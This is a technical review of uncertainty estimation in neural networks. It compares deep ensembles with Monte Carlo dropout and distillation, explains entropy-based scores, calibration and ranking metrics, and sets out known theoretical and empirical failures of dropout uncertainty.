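# Knowledge Distillation and Monte Carlo Dropout as Cheaper Substitutes for Ensembles in Uncertainty Estimation

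## Ensemble disagreement and how an uncertainty signal is judged

Uncertainty estimation attaches to each prediction a score that indicates how far to rely on it. The score is most useful when someone can act on it. One such use is routing, where the score determines whether a case stays with the model or goes to a human or a stronger system. For example, a hospital can let a neural network read the clear scans and send the doubtful ones to a radiologist, and a company can answer most questions with a small, cheap model and pass the rest to a large one.

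An ensemble, which is several networks trained separately on the same task, is a well-tried source of such a score. The networks' predictions tend to agree on inputs like those in the training data and to differ on inputs they handle badly, so the spread of the predictions works as a warning. Each additional network takes about as much compute as the first, so engineers often use Monte Carlo dropout or knowledge distillation instead to try to get a similar signal from a single network. How good these substitutes are depends on what the original signal contains and which of its qualities matter for routing.

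### One network, then several

A classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one of K classes. Its last layer produces a raw number (a logit) for each class, and the softmax function turns these into positive values that add up to one. People read these values as probabilities, such as 0.9 for "malignant" and 0.1 for "benign", and the largest is the classifier's confidence. This calculation doesn't guarantee that predictions with confidence 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Single networks are often overconfident, which is most troublesome on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data.

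Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a remedy that needs no new kind of network. Take one architecture and one training set. Start M copies from different random weights, feed each copy the data in its own random order, and train each to the end independently of the others. At inference, run all M on the input and average their probabilities. The result is a deep ensemble, each copy is a member, and the recommended number is five. (The original recipe also adds slightly perturbed training examples, an extra that helped only on some datasets.)

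Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried giving each member its own random resample of the data, but this made the results worse. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data. Random starting weights and a random order of training examples gave the members enough variety. When they trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on images of letters, the averaged prediction became less certain as they added members, as it should for images unlike the training data.

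Averaging also makes the predictions more accurate. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, averaging five members cut the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1%, and averaging ten cut it only slightly further, to 18.7%.

The ensemble needs M full training runs, storage for M times as many parameters, and M forward passes per query, where a forward pass is one run of an input through one network. The training runs can go in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, regard the computation needed for inference as more important than that needed for training. That seems right for any system in heavy use, because training happens once but every query requires the extra passes.

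### Splitting the uncertainty in two

The standard disagreement score starts from entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A prediction made with complete certainty has an entropy of 0 bits, and an even split between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit. Many papers use natural logarithms instead, which give entropy in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

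Write $p_m$ for the probabilities from member $m$ and $\bar p$ for the average over members. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total uncertainty}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{mean member entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The mean entropy of the members' predictions estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and would remain even for a perfect model. Disagreement among the members is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. The usual measure of disagreement is mutual information, the average drop in the ensemble's predictive entropy from learning which member to believe. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities.

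An example with four members and two classes shows how the split works. The second column of the table gives the probability that each member assigns to class 1, and the other columns are in bits.

| Input | Member outputs | Total uncertainty | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
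| C | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The averaged prediction is 0.5 for both A and B, with a total uncertainty of 1 bit, so it can't be used to tell them apart. On A, each member's own entropy is 1 bit, so none of the total comes from disagreement. On B, each member is nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.29 bits, and the other 0.71 bits come from disagreement between members. *JUCAL* (2026) starts from the same two cases and presents a method for calibrating ensembles that adjusts the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

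*Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) illustrates the difference with handwritten digits. One image could be either a 1 or a 4, and no amount of training would settle which. This is the situation behind input A. Another image shows a Roman IV, which is clear to a person but unfamiliar to a network trained only on Arabic numerals, and there one would hope for something like B.

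For input C, the members lean in opposite directions, but mutual information is almost zero because each member is close to undecided. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) warns of the same effect with many classes, where disagreement can look small if the members' predictions are diffuse but distinct. It describes an alternative that averages the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, over pairs of members. Averaged over pairs of different members, the divergence is still only about 0.08 bits for C, compared with about 2.5 for B.

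Mutual information is still used. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) uses the mutual information of a five-member ensemble to decide which images to withhold from automatic triage. The paper treats the score as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty and does not claim to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty completely.

### Calibration

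An uncertainty score can be judged on its level and on how it ranks cases. It can be good on one and bad on the other, and the two have different metrics.

Calibration concerns the level. Among all predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80% should turn out right. The expected calibration error (ECE) checks this by sorting the predictions into B bins by confidence. It takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the fraction of correct answers, then averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions in each bin:

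$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at confidence 0.9, 80 of them right, and another 100 at confidence 0.6, 60 of them right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0. Averaging them gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05, where lower is better.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) needs no bins. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class, averaged over cases. A probability of 0.9 on the true class gives an NLL of 0.11 nats and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. In the ImageNet experiment above, NLL fell from 0.959 with one member to 0.809 with five and 0.789 with ten. Adding the last five members doubled the computation but lowered NLL by less than a seventh as much as adding the previous four.

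The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes less severely than NLL. It takes the squared difference between each class probability and the outcome (1 for the true class, 0 for the others) and averages over the classes. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets the best expected score by outputting the true probabilities. But both reward accuracy as well as calibration, so NLL can improve without the model's stated confidences becoming more trustworthy.

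### Ranking

For routing, the ideal score ranks every case the model gets wrong above every case it gets right. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how close a score comes to this ordering. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. A perfect ordering gives 1, and a random one gives about 0.5. Researchers also use AUROC to measure how well a score separates out-of-distribution inputs from ordinary ones.

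Malinin and colleagues prefer the prediction rejection ratio. Cases are handed to a hypothetical expert who is always right, starting with the most uncertain, and the combined error rate of model and expert is plotted against the share of cases handed over. A random order gives, on average, a straight line that reaches zero when the expert has every case, while a perfect order gives a curve that reaches zero as soon as the expert has all the errors. The ratio is the area between the actual curve and the random line, divided by the area between the perfect curve and the random line. It is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for a random one and negative for an order worse than random. Algebraically, the ratio equals 2 × AUROC − 1 when the AUROC takes the model's errors as the positive cases, so the two metrics give the same information on different scales.

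A clinic planning its staffing can use a more concrete curve, which shows the model's accuracy on the cases it keeps at each referral rate. AUROC averages over all referral rates, but a clinic that can refer 10% of its cases needs the accuracy at that rate. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a model's curve with the best possible one. A model with accuracy $a$ that keeps a share $c$ of the cases can reach 100% accuracy on them if $c \le a$, and at most $a/c$ otherwise. If the model is 80% accurate overall, referring 10% of cases can raise its accuracy on the rest to at most 88.9%, and referring 20% could in principle raise it to 100%. Referring cases at random would leave it at 80%.

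The best score depends on whether the goal is to detect unfamiliar inputs or the ensemble's own mistakes. In 2019 Malinin and colleagues trained an ensemble of 100 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For detecting scene photographs from another collection, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.884 and total uncertainty 0.824. For detecting the ensemble's mistakes, confidence in the averaged prediction did better than mutual information. Its average precision, the share of flagged cases that are real errors averaged over thresholds, was 67%, against 58% for mutual information. This fits the four-member table, since ambiguous inputs like A produce many mistakes but get the lowest possible mutual information. Weiss and Tonella, comparing methods on four image tasks in 2022, also found that scores from information theory were often no better than simpler ones.

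### Same ranking, different level

Take five cases with an uncertainty score each, and then double every score.

| Case | Model's answer | Score | Doubled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | right | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 4 | right | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.45 | 0.90 |

A wrong answer can be paired with a right one in six ways, and the wrong answer has the higher score in five of them. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83, and the prediction rejection ratio is 0.67. Doubling the scores changes neither metric. A clinic that refers the 40% of cases with the highest scores will refer cases 4 and 5 whichever column it uses.

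A clinic with a fixed threshold of 0.25 has a different experience. Under the original scores it refers cases 4 and 5, and under the doubled scores cases 3, 4 and 5. Its workload has gone up by half. (It also catches the error in case 3, which it would otherwise have missed, so the change isn't all bad. It is just not what anyone planned for.)

Rabanser and Papernot prove more generally that any recalibration that preserves the order of the scores leaves the set of accepted cases unchanged at every referral rate, so it can't improve the accuracy on them. Some recalibration methods don't fully preserve the order. Temperature scaling, the most common way to recalibrate a network, divides all the logits by one constant, which can slightly change how cases rank by confidence when there are more than two classes. Methods that round scores into bins create ties and lose part of the order. In experiments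 on CIFAR-100 with three architectures, temperature scaling consistently lowered the ECE but left the distance from the ideal curve about the same. Ensembles of five came closest to the ideal curve, because averaging over members reorders the cases.

The thyroid study recalibrates each member before computing disagreement. Unlike rescaling the finished score, this can change the ranking, either improving or worsening it.

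Good calibration therefore does not guarantee good routing. A model that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence is no help in choosing which answers to refer. Good routing does not guarantee good calibration either. If the same model gave 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one, its AUROC would be 1 and its ECE about 0.19.

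The gap between calibration and ranking also appears in real systems, though it is less extreme. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) trained a network to mark blood vessels in retinal images and derived an uncertainty score for each pixel in two ways, from 30 Monte Carlo dropout passes and from six flipped or rotated copies of the image. The ECEs were nearly equal, at 0.038 for dropout and 0.037 for the copies, but the AUROC for finding wrongly marked pixels was 0.722 for dropout and 0.881 for the copies. Temperature scaling did not change the dropout AUROC. The ECE figures vary between sections of the paper, so the similarity in calibration is weaker evidence than the difference in ranking.

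The level still matters, because many routers in practice use a fixed threshold. Weiss and Tonella set theirs on clean validation data, so that only a chosen share of correct answers would raise a false alarm. With that share at 10%, an ensemble scored by mutual information kept 88% of clean handwritten digits and made almost no mistakes on them. On corrupted digits, the same threshold kept 42%. Accuracy was 98% on the corrupted digits it kept, compared with 74% on all of them without referral. This is safer, but it raises the referral rate from 12% to 58%, and someone has to read those cases.

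### What disagreement leaves out

Input D in the four-member table has zero mutual information and low total uncertainty, which is appropriate if class 1 is correct. If class 1 is wrong, all four members have made the same mistake with the same confidence, and no score computed from their outputs can reveal it. The members share an architecture, a training set and a training objective, so we should expect some mistakes of this kind.

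Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, extend this into a general criticism of epistemic uncertainty estimates. A model can be wrong because its family of functions is too limited, because limited data and regularisation (techniques that keep a network from fitting noise) systematically bias its predictions, because of chance in the training sample or the training run, or because the world has changed since training. A deep ensemble accounts only for chance in the training run. *Position* demonstrates the problem with a curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. All the networks in the ensemble failed to follow the oscillations, and their disagreement stayed low where their predictions were wrong. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty rose there instead, because each network had fitted its own error as if it were noise.

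Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much uncertainty an ensemble misses because its networks all share one training sample. They retrained whole ensembles on many randomly reweighted versions of the same data and split the resulting mutual information into a part due to the data and a part due to the random seeds. The seeds accounted for most of it, which is reassuring and helps explain why deep ensembles work as well as they do. However, neither part includes mistakes that every network repeats on every version of the data.

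Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case where disagreement vanishes although much remains to be learned. A coin toss fixes a hidden fact. All the training examples come from a region where the labels are independent of that fact. The query comes from another region, where the label follows the fact 90% of the time, so anyone who knew the fact could predict the label well. The training data contain no information about the fact, so the best available prediction is an even split, and well-trained networks all converge on it. In an experiment with eight small networks, mutual information fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. Calibration checks don't reveal the problem either, because half of the labels do come out each way.

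The four outputs are the same as for input A, but the cause is different. This does limited harm to a router, because total uncertainty is still at its maximum and a rule based on it would refer the case. The collapse also depends on the training objective having a single best solution. Young regards an ordinary deep ensemble, trained once on one dataset, as closer to the opposite situation, where many solutions fit the data equally well and disagreement reflects the scale of the random starting weights. In Young's linear version of that situation, the variance across members differs from the correct Bayesian variance by a constant factor, which can be any size. Young counts this as a failure, and the size of the variance is indeed wrong. But the factor is the same for every input, so the ranking is exactly right, and a router that refers a fixed share of cases would refer the same ones as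 it would with the correct variance.

Input D, where the members confidently make the same mistake, is a more serious problem, and approximating the ensemble with less computation adds no information that would help detect it. Monte Carlo dropout trains and stores one network, runs it several times per query with random units switched off, and treats the outputs as if they came from separate members. Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate the ensemble, its teacher. Each query then needs only a single pass, but the ensemble still has to be trained first.

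## How Monte Carlo dropout produces an uncertainty estimate

Dropout was introduced as a way to train networks, and its use for estimating uncertainty came a few years later. A network with many parameters can memorise its training examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new inputs. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed countering this by leaving out a random selection of the network's units at each training step (Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee, 2019, *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*). A unit is one of the numbers that a layer computes and passes to the next.

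The training program draws a mask, which is a list of zeros and ones with one entry per unit. Each entry is 0 with probability $p$, the dropout rate, and 1 otherwise. The program multiplies the units' outputs by the mask and divides the result by $1-p$, so that the average output stays the same as without dropout. The original advice was a rate of 0.2 for the inputs and 0.5 for the hidden layers, with no dropout on the final outputs. (Some papers use $p$ for the probability of keeping a unit. Here it is always the probability of dropping one.)

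Dropout keeps a unit from depending on a few particular others, since those may be missing at the next training step. It also resembles training an ensemble. A layer of 20 units has over a million possible masks, and each mask picks out a smaller network, though all of these networks share one set of weights. After training, engineers normally switch dropout off and run the full network once to approximate the average of the smaller ones. This gives a prediction but doesn't measure how much the smaller networks' predictions differ.

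### From random masks to a score

Monte Carlo dropout leaves the masks on. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, set out the procedure, which for each query is as follows:

1. Draw a fresh mask for every dropout layer.
2. Run the input through the masked network and store the output.
3. Repeat until there are $T$ outputs.
4. Average the outputs to get the prediction, and measure how far they differ to get the uncertainty.

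For a classifier, the usual measure of disagreement is again mutual information, computed across passes instead of ensemble members. For regression, the measure is the variance of the $T$ outputs. Gal and Ghahramani add the same constant to this variance for every input to account for noise in the data.

Only the dropout layers should be random during prediction. Some other layers also behave differently in training. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales values in training using statistics of the current batch of examples. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that replace slow engineering simulations, keeps the dropout layers random and runs the rest of the model in normal inference mode.

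Gal and Ghahramani demonstrated the procedure on handwritten digits. They trained LeNet, a small image network, with a dropout rate of 0.5 before its last layer. They then rotated an image of a 1 through twelve positions and ran each version through the network 100 times. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the two classified as 5, the probabilities varied greatly between passes, although a single pass can assign a high probability to one digit on such an image. They suggest asking a person to label inputs like these, which is the simplest form of routing.

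### The spread in one linear layer

It is possible to work out exactly what the masks measure when the output is a weighted sum of the units in one layer. Let unit $i$ have activation $a_i$ and weight $w_i$, so that it contributes $c_i = w_i a_i$. With dropout, the output is

$$f = \sum_i \frac{m_i}{1-p}\, c_i$$

where $m_i$ is 1 with probability $1-p$ and 0 otherwise. The average of $m_i$ is $1-p$, so the average of $f$ is $\sum_i c_i$, which doesn't depend on the rate. The variance of $m_i$ is $p(1-p)$, and dividing $m_i$ by $1-p$ divides its variance by $(1-p)^2$. The masks for different units are independent, so their variances add:

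$$\text{Var}(f) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i (w_i a_i)^2$$

Take three units that contribute 2, −1 and 0.5. The squares add up to 5.25, and the rate determines the rest.

| Dropout rate | Mean output | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.31 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.25 | 2.29 |

The last row is easy to check by hand. At a rate of 0.5, the eight possible masks are equally likely and give outputs of 0, 4, −2, 1, 2, 5, −1 and 3, which have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 5.25.

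So the same weights, applied to the same input, yield a variance nine times larger when the user changes the rate from 0.1 to 0.5. Like doubling every score, this changes the level of the uncertainty but not the ranking, because the factor $p/(1-p)$ is the same for every input. (With several dropout layers or a softmax the factor no longer separates so neatly, and the ranking can change too.)

The sum of squares depends on how the output is divided among the units. If 100 units contributed 0.015 each, the output would still be 1.5, but the variance at a dropout rate of 0.5 would be 0.02 instead of 5.25. The formula has no term for how much training data lay near the input, so the data can affect the spread only through the learned weights and the resulting activations.

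That indirect influence can be considerable. During training, the masks add noise to the output, which raises the error on the training examples, so training tends to find weights that keep the noise small on those examples. Gal and Ghahramani saw some of this compensation when they fitted about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Early in training, a network with a dropout rate of 0.1 had a smaller spread than one with a rate of 0.2, but the difference had almost disappeared by the end.

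The same experiment shows that the spread beyond the data depends on the network's activation function. In networks with rectified linear units (ReLU), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, the uncertainty grew as the prediction moved further past the last measurement, but in networks with tanh units it stayed bounded. The variance formula suggests that this happens because a ReLU unit's activation can keep growing with the input, while a tanh unit's can't exceed 1.

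### The Bayesian interpretation

Gal and Ghahramani had a theoretical reason for treating this spread as uncertainty. In Bayesian statistics one starts with a prior distribution over a network's weights and updates it on the data to get a posterior, which gives high probability to weights that explain the data well. A prediction then averages over the whole posterior, and its spread reflects what the data leave open. Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible for large networks. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution $q$, adjusted to be as close to the posterior as possible in Kullback-Leibler divergence. That amounts to minimising

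$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{q(\omega)}\bigl[\log p(Y \mid X, \omega)\bigr] + \text{KL}\bigl(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\bigr)$$

where $\omega$ stands for all the weights, $X$ and $Y$ for the training inputs and labels, and $p(\omega)$ for the prior. The first term rewards fitting the data, and the second penalises straying from the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani chose $q$ to be the distribution that dropout produces, in which fixed weight matrices have randomly zeroed columns. They estimated the first term with one random mask per training example, as dropout training already does. The second term reduced approximately to a penalty on large weights, which most engineers already use as weight decay. The resulting objective has the same form as the ordinary dropout objective. On this reading, anyone who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay has already done approximate Bayesian inference, and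 each of the $T$ passes uses weights sampled from the approximate posterior. The model behind that posterior is a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and with the usual settings its uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

The argument holds only if dropout is applied before every weight layer, which was not the case in the LeNet experiment. It also ties the weight decay $\lambda$ to the assumed noise in the data. The assumed noise variance is $2N\lambda / \bigl((1-p)\,l^2\bigr)$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, $p$ is the dropout rate and $l$ is a length scale that expresses how quickly the function may vary. With 10,000 examples, a weight decay of 0.0001, a dropout rate of 0.1 and a length scale of 1, this variance is 2.2, whatever the real noise may be. Someone who chose the weight decay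 for accuracy alone has therefore made an assumption about noise, probably without knowing it. Minimising a divergence finds only the best member of the chosen family, which may still be far from the posterior.

A more technical difficulty is that, for fixed weights, dropout can produce only finitely many weight settings, one for each mask. A continuous posterior gives any finite set of settings a probability of zero, so the divergence between the dropout distribution and the posterior is infinite. Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, list several faults in the variational framework, including an ill-defined objective and priors that lead to undefined or pathological posteriors. Ghahramani was one of the two people who first proposed the interpretation.

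The method can still be useful in practice. In the 2015 experiments, dropout had a better predictive log-likelihood than two earlier Bayesian approximations on all ten regression datasets. On Boston house prices, the log-likelihood fell from −2.46 to −2.59 when Gal and Ghahramani set the dropout rate to zero. But the derivation alone doesn't establish that the spread is reliable for a given network, so this has to be tested.

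### Does the spread shrink as data accumulate?

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as a model sees more data. Ian Osband argued in a 2016 note that the uncertainty estimate from dropout with a fixed rate need not do so. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) corrected an error in the note's derivation but kept its conclusion.

In their general argument, someone copies every training example a thousand times. The average loss for any given weights stays the same, so the same weights minimise it. The dropout rate is fixed, so the masks also have the same distribution. The spread of the predictions is therefore identical, although a Bayesian who treated the copies as independent observations would have become far more certain.

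Osband and colleagues also analyzed a small linear network with $d$ units that estimates the mean of a random quantity. All the units end up with equal weights, and the standard deviation of the prediction is the predicted mean times $\sqrt{p/((1-p)d)}$, which agrees with the variance formula above. For 100 units and a dropout rate of 0.5, the standard deviation is 10% of the mean after either ten or ten million observations. If each observation had noise with a standard deviation of 1, the proper uncertainty about the mean would be about 0.32 after ten observations and 0.0003 after ten million. Changing the weight decay doesn't help, because it scales the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor.

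Monte Carlo dropout can also underestimate uncertainty. In an example from *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), an earlier paper that Osband co-wrote, the dropout spread fell almost to zero wherever there were data, even though the data were noisy.

Osband and colleagues were concerned with agents that learn by trial and error. This is a serious flaw for such agents, because an agent whose uncertainty never shrinks never stops experimenting. It matters less for routing, because the duplication argument concerns the overall level of the spread, not how inputs rank against each other. A clinic with a fixed threshold would need to set it again after each retraining, and should probably do that anyway.

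Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, agree that a fixed dropout rate is a defect and instead let the rate change during training. With a fixed rate, training can reduce the spread only by shrinking the weights, which the network also needs for fitting the data. Earlier users had tuned the rate by training one network per candidate value and comparing them on validation data. This takes weeks with large vision models, and the number of combinations multiplies if each layer has its own rate.

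Concrete dropout learns the rates together with the weights. Gradient descent can't adjust the probability behind a mask of zeros and ones, because the mask jumps from one value to the other. So the method replaces each entry with a number between 0 and 1 that varies smoothly with the rate:

$$\tilde z = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

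Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the sigmoid function maps any number into that range. With a small temperature $t$, such as 0.1, most values of $\tilde z$ are close to 1 (the unit is dropped) or close to 0 (it stays). The term for the divergence from the prior pushes each dropout rate towards 0.5. The objective divides this term by the number of training examples, so it has less effect as the dataset grows, and the rates can fall.

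Gal and colleagues tested this on points scattered around a straight line. The learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer with 10 training points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. Epistemic uncertainty also fell. By the linear-layer formula, the change in rates alone would reduce the variance by a factor of 1.5 to 4, so any larger reduction must come from the weights.

In labeling every pixel of street scenes, learned dropout rates did marginally better than a hand-tuned rate of 0.2 (67.4 against 67.2 on a measure of overlap with the true regions) and also improved calibration. But they gave a worse log-likelihood than hand-tuned dropout on eight of nine small regression datasets. The two methods became roughly even only after a further step that re-estimated the noise level.

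Learned dropout rates are still in use. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* uses them because different layers may need different amounts of noise, but cautions that a layer's rate does not measure how much uncertainty comes from that layer. Osband and colleagues had already replied that learning the rates improves the approximation in the long run, but with no guarantee of how fast it improves or how close it gets to exact inference. Learning the rates is also of limited use for routing, because each layer has one rate for all inputs once training ends, and that rate can't single out unfamiliar inputs.

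### Gaps between clusters of data

Suppose a model was trained on many patients in their twenties and many in their sixties, with a gap in between. A good uncertainty score should be higher for a 45-year-old than for patients in either group. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the spread of dropout predictions can't show this pattern in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no dropout on the inputs.

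The proof follows from the variance formula. The activation of hidden unit $i$ is $\text{ReLU}(b_i(x))$, where $b_i(x)$ is a linear function of the input plus a constant, so

$$\text{Var}\,f(x) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2\,\text{ReLU}(b_i(x))^2$$

Each term is convex, because it is zero on one side of a boundary and rises like a parabola on the other. The variance is a sum of these terms, so it is convex too. Between any two inputs, it never exceeds the larger of its values at those inputs, which means that if it is low at both clusters, it is also low everywhere between them.

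The variance can even be lowest midway between the data points. Suppose a network has two hidden units, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$, with output weights of 1 and a dropout rate of 0.5. Its variance is $x^2$. If the data are at $x=-1$ and $x=1$, the variance is 1 at both points and 0 halfway between them. The restriction holds for every set of weights, so no choice of rate, prior or training method can remove it.

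Foong and colleagues checked that the approximation is at fault. They trained networks of 50 hidden units on two clusters of points. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way to sample from the true posterior, gave markedly more uncertainty in the gap between the clusters than near the data. Monte Carlo dropout gave as little uncertainty in the gap as near the data.

Networks with two hidden layers don't have this restriction. Foong and colleagues proved that such a network, if wide enough and without dropout on its inputs, can approximate any continuous mean and any continuous variance as closely as desired. But the proof only shows that suitable weights exist, and when they trained deeper networks with the usual objective, similar failures often persisted. Their datasets were small and had few input variables, so it was common for one case to lie between others. It is harder to say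 how often that happens among photographs, which have thousands of pixels each.

A recent comparison suggests that the problem persists in ordinary two-layer networks. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) generated data from a known curve, a sine wave plus a random parabola, and left out all training points between −0.5 and 0.5. They used 15, 50 or 150 points with noise of standard deviation 0.05, and repeated the 50-point case with noise of 0.2. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, with a dropout rate of 0.15 on both. They compared it with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled from the posterior.

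The 95% intervals of both Bayesian models widened in the gap and outside the range of the data, but the dropout interval had nearly the same width everywhere. More noise made the dropout interval wider, but its width was still nearly uniform. Four networks with different random starts gave different mean predictions, but all had a nearly uniform spread.

They repeated the test in two dimensions, with a ring-shaped training region and a pattern of ripples in the hole, where there was no training data. The dropout network, now with 124 units per layer, had 10,000 training points and the Gaussian process had 500, so that both fitted the training region about equally well. Inside the hole, the dropout network made large errors, but its variance was the same as outside. Rescaling the variance can't fix this, because it doesn't change which predictions rank as more uncertain.

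Combining dropout networks with different random starts largely restored the expected shape, because the networks disagreed more where data were missing, but this means training an ensemble again.

These are toy problems with small networks, a single dropout rate and numerical outputs instead of classes, and the paper doesn't state how many passes it used. Djupskås and colleagues call for further experiments before anyone rejects the method. Their result differs from the carbon dioxide example, where the spread did grow beyond the data. Both outcomes are consistent with the variance formula, because the spread grows with the size of the activations, which may or may not increase away from the training points.

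Evidence from image classifiers is more favorable, at least on calibration. Mitros and Mac Namee (2019), in *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation*, compared three architectures with and without Monte Carlo dropout on three image datasets. Dropout lowered the expected calibration error in seven of the nine comparisons. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the error fell from 0.068 to 0.042 for VGG16, an older network, but rose slightly for the two newer architectures. Better calibration doesn't imply better ranking, as Maganti's results on retinal images showed.

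### What it saves, and how many passes it needs

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run and one stored set of weights, and it works on existing networks as long as they have dropout layers, which many large language models lack. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) gives lower training time and storage as the method's main benefit. In *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth*, by Rodríguez-Puigvert, Martínez-Cantín and Civera (2021), a network that estimates distances from a single photograph took up 56 megabytes with dropout, while an ensemble of 18 took up about a gigabyte.

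During inference, however, each pass took 3 to 4 milliseconds on the graphics card used, whether it came from a mask or from a separate network. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run in parallel, taking no longer than a single pass. This requires spare hardware capacity, and the total computation is still $T$ times that of one pass.

Whether the method saves computation therefore depends on the number of passes. If the outputs follow a roughly normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2(T-1)}$, which is 24% for 10 passes, 13% for 30 and 7% for 100. Errors of this size matter little for telling a clear case from a doubtful one, but they change the ranking of cases whose true scores are close together. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots and found 10 enough for a reasonable estimate. Rodríguez-Puigvert and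 colleagues saw hardly any improvement beyond 18 passes on computer-generated rooms, or beyond 32 on real ones. More passes only bring the estimate closer to the actual spread of the dropout network's outputs, so they don't help if that spread stays flat where it should rise.

Running 32 passes in sequence, at 3 to 4 milliseconds each, takes about a tenth of a second, while the usual five-member ensemble takes 15 to 20 milliseconds. Monte Carlo dropout can therefore need several times as much computation per query as the ensemble it replaces. It is worth using when training or memory is the bottleneck, or when someone distils the samples into a student that needs only one pass.

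Confining dropout to the end of the network reduces the computation without a student. Everything before the first dropout layer is then the same on every pass, so the program can compute it once, store it and repeat only the rest. If the last layer accounts for 1% of the computation, 30 samples take about as much computation as 1.3 full passes. For a linear last layer, sampling is unnecessary because the formula $\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i (w_i a_i)^2$ gives the variance of each output before the softmax.

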